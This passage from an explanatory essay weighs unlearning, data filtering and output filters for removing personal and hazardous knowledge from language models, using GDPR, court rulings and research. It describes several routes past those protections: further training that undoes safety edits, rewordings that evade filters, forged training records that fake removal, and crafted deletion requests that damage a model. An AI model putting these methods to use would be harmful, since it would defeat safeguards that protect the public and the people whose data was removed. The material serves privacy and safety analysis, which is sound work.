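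The filtered models also resisted learning hazardous knowledge through further training. Training on general Wikipedia text didn't improve their hazardous knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. This amounted to 160,000 passages, a hundred times the 1,600 in McKinney and colleagues' attack. The two teams used different models and tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but we would expect such a gap if filtering prevents knowledge from forming and most edits only hide it.

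Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made this less effective, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined further training with a supplied passage. Training models on false biology documents also showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

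For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let the model read a database of sensitive documents only when it is serving trusted users. Anthropic could then, in principle, serve both vetted researchers and the public with one set of weights that lacked the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists, and only the party that trains a model can do it. It may also work less well for larger models, which might infer missing facts from related ones.

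### Edit or guardrail for a closed model

An edit to a closed model's weights applies however someone accesses that version of the model. The edited weights still give some protection if a filter fails, if an employee calls the model without one, or if the weights leak, in which case a guardrail gives none.

However, an API user sees only outputs, and the experiments on question forms show that edits can fail against this user too. When somebody finds a wording that gets past a filter, the owner can add a rule the same day and search the logs for similar attempts. A new edit takes longer and may damage the model's other knowledge.

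On this evidence, an edit isn't clearly safer than a well-maintained guardrail against API users. The risk of leaked weights is a better reason to edit, but a weak one with current methods, since anyone able to steal and run a large model could probably also train it for a few hundred steps to undo the edit. An owner can also use both, which makes sense if the edit does little damage to the model.

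### Edit or guardrail for an open-weight model

For an open model, an edit is safer than a guardrail because the edit is part of the file that people download. A stranger who downloads the edited model and asks for Ingrid's address may not get it. Most people who want an address won't train a model to get it, so an edit that stops them is worth having.

Relying on an edit is harder to justify when the knowledge is hazardous. People who want to build a weapon have more reason to try to recover it, and if one of them succeeds, that person can share the restored weights with everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues note that existing protections for open models consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. An owner who trusted such an edit might publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and couldn't recall the copies afterwards. Filtering the data before training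 has much better evidence behind it for this kind of knowledge, and an owner who has already trained on the data would be safer keeping the weights private.

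## Deletion requests: what the requester can demand and check

Ingrid Solberg can't change the model that gives strangers her home address, but European law may let her make a company erase her data. A request under Article 17 of the GDPR goes to a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If the request is valid, the controller must erase the data without undue delay. The model owner could be the controller for the training data, and the company that runs the chatbot could be the controller for its own logs and documents, so Ingrid may have to write to both.

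She also needs a legal ground. One is that the controller processed her data unlawfully, which European regulators mention specifically in connection with AI models (Velli, 2024). Another is that she objects to the processing. Developers who train on web pages usually rely on their "legitimate interests" rather than on consent, in which case they must erase the data of a person who objects unless they have overriding reasons to keep it. Article 17 also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so it should be easier to get a private address on a club's membership list erased than a newspaper report about a politician.

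The controller has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. If it refuses, it must explain why, and Ingrid can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

A file with Ingrid's name and address contains personal data, but it is much less clear whether a model's weights do. If they don't, Article 17 doesn't entitle her to have the weights changed, though she can still demand changes to the training files and the chatbot's answers.

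### What regulators have said about weights and filters

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. On that view, people can't demand erasure from the model, but they can still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Ingrid could then ask only for deletion of the stored files and a filter that reliably blocks her address.

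The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It considers that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous, and it leaves national authorities to decide case by case. In its view, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, authorities should apply existing guidance on anonymisation, whose tests include whether anyone could single out a person or link records about them.

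A filter helps with queries but doesn't prevent extraction from the weights. The owner of a closed model might still argue that outsiders are very unlikely to get the weights, but an owner who has published them can't. An edit to the weights could help with both parts of the test, but only if the information is hard to recover afterwards, and the experiments on further training suggest it often isn't.

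According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the EDPB's examples of protective measures include output filters, unlearning techniques, and methods applied after training to "remove or suppress" personal data. Such measures can help a controller show that its interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned. This does not mean the EDPB accepts a filter as a complete answer to a valid erasure request.

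Authorities can also act without waiting for Ingrid. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that they may fine a developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase unlawfully processed data. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous after unlawful training, the earlier breach shouldn't make later use of the model unlawful. That gives developers a reason to actually remove the personal data, provided they can prove they have done so.

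In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Ever, a cloud storage app, delete both user data and the models trained on it, according to *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Deleting a model certainly removes the information in it, but few regulators are likely to order the deletion of a general-purpose language model because of one address.

### What companies do with a request

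Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a July 2025 meeting between academic researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or editing their weights to remove information. Most developers used filters to stop unwanted information from reaching users.

One reason was that it is hard to find all the data about a person. People write the same address in many ways, and training data usually has no index of who appears in it. A developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but doing this for every book, or for every person who asks, may not be feasible. Ingrid can make the search easier by saying which page her address was on.

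Even a complete search finds only what is written in the dataset. Gray and Smith give the example of a dataset with two sentences, one saying that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and the other that his house is in Washington, DC. A model could infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, but a developer who searched for statements placing her there would find nothing to delete.

Developers could also collect requests and handle them together the next time they retrain, but the researchers saw problems with this too. Removing a lot of data at once may make the model worse at other things. Developers with a mature model may also prefer to keep updating it rather than train a new one from scratch, so the next full retraining might be years away.

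OpenAI introduced a web form for removal requests in 2023 and asked people to supply prompts that had produced their personal data. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied to a request about the error that it couldn't correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but this would also block all other information about that person.

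OpenAI has also blocked a name unintentionally. In late 2024, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" and a handful of others made ChatGPT stop mid-response with an error. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and the name soon worked again. If a company offers to block Ingrid's name, she should ask whether it can block the combination of her name and address instead.

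### Do the weights contain a copy?

Two courts gave different answers to a related copyright question in November 2025. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that represents composers, songwriters and music publishers, in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court largely granted GEMA's claims against two OpenAI companies for an injunction, disclosure and damages. The court dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

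ChatGPT had produced the lyrics when given very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data in the model that corresponded to the lyrics. The court disagreed and accepted that the lyrics were embedded in the weights because people could get them out. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court found both "the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in the chatbot's answers to be infringements.

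A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. For one of its claims, Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model doesn't store any of the pictures and that its weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features" it learned, as the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her.

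If the Munich court is right that the weights contain a copy of the lyrics, a filter that stops a chatbot from printing them would not fully solve the copyright problem, because the copy would remain. If the weights contain no copy, as the London judge held, stopping the output may be all that copyright law requires for a model already in use.

Getty's case also shows how suppression can settle a dispute. Getty had complained about particular pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, but dropped this claim at the end of the trial. It said it no longer needed an injunction because Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory and suggests that Getty probably had other reasons for dropping the claim.

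The two rulings conflict less than they might seem to, because they apply different laws to different kinds of model and because GEMA could show that simple prompts made the model output long passages of text. A model may memorise a famous song that appears on thousands of web pages and still retain nothing recognisable of most pictures it trained on. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues in its appeal that an "infringing copy" doesn't have to contain a copy, so it could win without proving that the weights contain one.

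Neither ruling was final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the Munich case as pending before the Higher Regional Court. In London, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026.

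The EU's highest court may also clarify the matter in C-250/25, a pending Hungarian case about Google's chatbot. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned this case. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would give developers a strong reason to filter outputs, whatever the court decides about weights.

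None of these cases decides what should happen to Ingrid's address. Copyright protects the wording of a song, but data protection covers a fact about a person, whatever wording the model uses. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that testing whether a model reproduces exact passages may be enough for a copyright claim but not for a privacy claim.

### What a requester can learn from the answers

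If the company tells Ingrid that it has dealt with her request, she can check by asking the chatbot where she lives. If it still gives her address, something has gone wrong, but she can't be sure the address came from the weights. Many chatbots can search the web, and this one might have found the club's page.

If the chatbot doesn't give the address, she has learned less than she might think. Assume that it reveals the address with probability $p$ each time she asks, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no leak in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest leak rate that her test can't reasonably exclude:

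$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 attempts without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, Ingrid would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak, and the result would apply only to the kinds of question she tried. One expert at the roundtable pointed out that such tests measure how likely a system is to behave as intended and can't give a yes or no answer.

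No number of questions would tell her whether the company removed the address or only suppressed it. Let $Q_R$ be the answers of a system that has removed the information and $Q_S$ the answers of one that only suppresses it. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between them on any input, measured as the greatest gap in the probability of any set of answers. Whatever rule Ingrid uses to decide that the address is gone, the chance that she accepts each system differs by at most

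$$\big|\Pr_{Q_R}(\text{accept})-\Pr_{Q_S}(\text{accept})\big|\le n\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001 and she asks 100 questions, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so a test that accepts 95% of systems that removed the address would also accept at least 85% of those that only hide it. If the two systems give identical answers, $\delta$ is zero and her test can't distinguish them. This is why the company in Baumhauer and colleagues' counterexample could keep its old model unnoticed.

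Real filters are often easier to spot because they may return a refusal, whereas a model retrained without the address would normally return a guess or "I don't know." But a refusal doesn't prove that the weights are unchanged, because an owner can also edit the weights to produce refusals. A plausible wrong answer doesn't prove removal either, because a router can pass the requester's question to a small model that wasn't trained on the address.

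A filter can also make it harder to prove that a model's weights contain particular data. GEMA relied on lyrics that anyone could retrieve with a simple prompt. If OpenAI had blocked those prompts from the beginning, GEMA would have needed other evidence that the lyrics were in the weights. Ingrid should therefore save any answer that contains her address before she sends her request.

### Stating which claim a method supports

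Feng and colleagues propose that anyone who uses unlearning methods through an API should state which of three claims they are making: suppression in the deployed product, robust access control, or removal. They argue that without this distinction black-box unlearning may turn into filtering that nobody can audit. Applied to Ingrid's address, the claims might mean the following:

| Claim | What the company tells Ingrid | Suitable evidence |
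|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Our chatbot doesn't give your address in ordinary use | The questions asked and the share of answers that revealed it |
| Robust access control | It also withholds your address from people who try to get around the block | Tests with a stated range of rewordings and a stated number of attempts |
| Removal | Nobody can recover your address from the weights | Attempts at recovery by someone who has the weights, or records of retraining |

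A company that reaches the model only through an API can use its own tests to support a claim of suppression. It can also support a claim of robust access control, although Feng and colleagues say researchers still need to develop methods that specify which rewordings they cover. The company can't support a claim of removal, because it hasn't changed the weights and can't examine them. At best, it can pass on a statement from the model owner.

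The proposal is useful even if companies don't adopt it voluntarily. Ingrid can ask in her request which of the three the company is offering, and a regulator could require an answer. A company that writes only "we have deleted your data" could mean that it deleted a log, added a filter or retrained the model.

### What an owner could show an auditor

A model owner could let an independent auditor examine the weights and the training records. Feng and colleagues want such an audit to cover what the model was supposed to forget, how the testers chose their questions, what access the method needed, which other models it used, and how much computing each stage took. The computing records help check the owner's account, because an owner who claims to have retrained a large model but recorded only a few minutes of computing must have done something else.

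The auditor could then try to recover the address from the weights, for example with the test that reteaches the model part of the forgotten information. Ingrid would have to give the auditor her address so that it knows what to look for, but she doesn't need to receive the weights herself. The auditor must also check that customers are getting the model it examined. With any filters turned off, it could send the same prompts to the service and to its own copy of the weights and compare the answers.

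Good records matter because outsiders can rarely reconstruct a training run afterwards. Getty also claimed that Stability had copied its pictures in the UK during training, but eventually dropped that claim too. Mondaq reports that the complexity of the training made it difficult to establish what had happened where, and that Stability's limited record-keeping made this harder.

Gray and Smith describe how saving a model's weights before adding new data would help with both retraining and auditing. The developer can later restart from the saved weights and leave out the unwanted data. An auditor could rerun that training and check that it produces the weights the developer now uses. Developers could also train a base model on safe material first and leave the data that people are most likely to want removed until the end of training.

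Even complete records have limits as proof. Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses a small batch of examples $B_t$ to adjust the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g(\theta_t,B_t)$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient on the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose one batch contained the club's membership list. If the owner can find another batch $B'_t$ that lacks the list but gives almost the same gradient, it can record $B'_t$ instead. The record then describes a training run that never used Ingrid's address but ends with practically the same weights.

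An auditor can't conclude from plausible final weights alone that the owner left the requester's page out of training. The auditor also needs a reason to trust the training record, for instance because the owner deposited a tamper-proof fingerprint of each batch before anyone asked for a deletion. Requiring a rerun of the training steps to match the record exactly would also make forgery harder, but different hardware rounds numbers differently, so auditors usually have to tolerate small discrepancies.

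Even an honest record proves only what the owner did, such as retraining without the club's page. It doesn't rule out that another page contained the address, that the model can infer it, or that someone kept a copy of the old weights. Most owners could realistically offer a documented search of the training data, a description of what they changed, and the results of an independent attempt to recover the information.

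### Requests that make a model forget too much

An owner that accepts deletion requests also has to consider dishonest ones. Hu and colleagues studied a service that runs a model for its developer but doesn't have the training data, so it relies on the examples uploaded by the person requesting deletion. They found that someone with only black-box access to the model could alter those examples so that unlearning them removed more from the model than it should, which they call over-unlearning. In tests on several kinds of classifier and unlearning method, a few altered examples could seriously reduce the model's performance.

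The service can check whether an uploaded example looks normal and whether its label matches the model's own prediction. These checks offer limited protection because Hu and colleagues designed their altered examples to pass them. An owner that still has the training data can protect the model better by using the upload only to find the matching record, then unlearning its own copy. It can also test the edited model on a retain set before release and discard the edit if scores fall more than expected.

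Using the owner's own copy doesn't prevent all manipulation. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which an adversary contributed misleading examples to the training data and later asked to have some of them deleted. After being retrained on the remaining data, the model misclassified an input the adversary had chosen. In other earlier work, altered data forced the owner to retrain the model completely, which takes a lot of computing time.

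These experiments used classifiers, whereas a request about a language model is more likely to consist of ordinary text. Such a request can still cause the problem without any bad intent. If Ingrid attaches the whole membership list and the owner applies gradient ascent to it, the model may also forget the club's name and the other members. The owner should cut her submission down to the facts she wants forgotten. It should also check who is asking, since a company might otherwise submit the form under somebody else's name to remove truthful criticism.

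### Deletions that reveal the deleted data

Unlearning can also expose the information it is supposed to protect. If a firm publishes its total payroll before and after one employee leaves, anyone can subtract the two figures to find that person's salary. Hu and colleagues (2024) show that comparing a model before and after unlearning can similarly reveal information about the deleted data.

An adversary with the model's weights from before and after the deletion could reconstruct features of the deleted example, such as what a picture looked like, because the difference between the weights contains information about that example's gradient. An adversary with only API access to both versions could infer the example's label, meaning its category. The attacks worked on retrained models as well as edited ones, so even a perfect deletion doesn't prevent them.

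The attack on the weights is a greater concern for open models because their original files stay in circulation. It also matters when a developer sends each new version to another company to host. That company may be able to find out what the developer deleted, even if it runs the service honestly.

Ingrid's deletion request could slightly reduce the privacy of another club member who never made one. Hu and colleagues cite research in which removing some training examples made it easier to tell that certain others had been in the training data.

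Hu and colleagues tested three defences, but all reduced the model's usefulness too much. They worked with classifiers, and reconstructing one address from the changes to a large language model may well be harder. Until somebody tests this, an owner can at least shut down the old version promptly and avoid publishing new weights for each request.

Handling many requests in one update should also help, because the difference between the two versions then reflects all of them. But Ingrid would have to wait for the next batch, and the GDPR allows the owner at most three months, even for a complex request. If the next update is further away than that, the owner will need to filter her address from the answers in the meantime.
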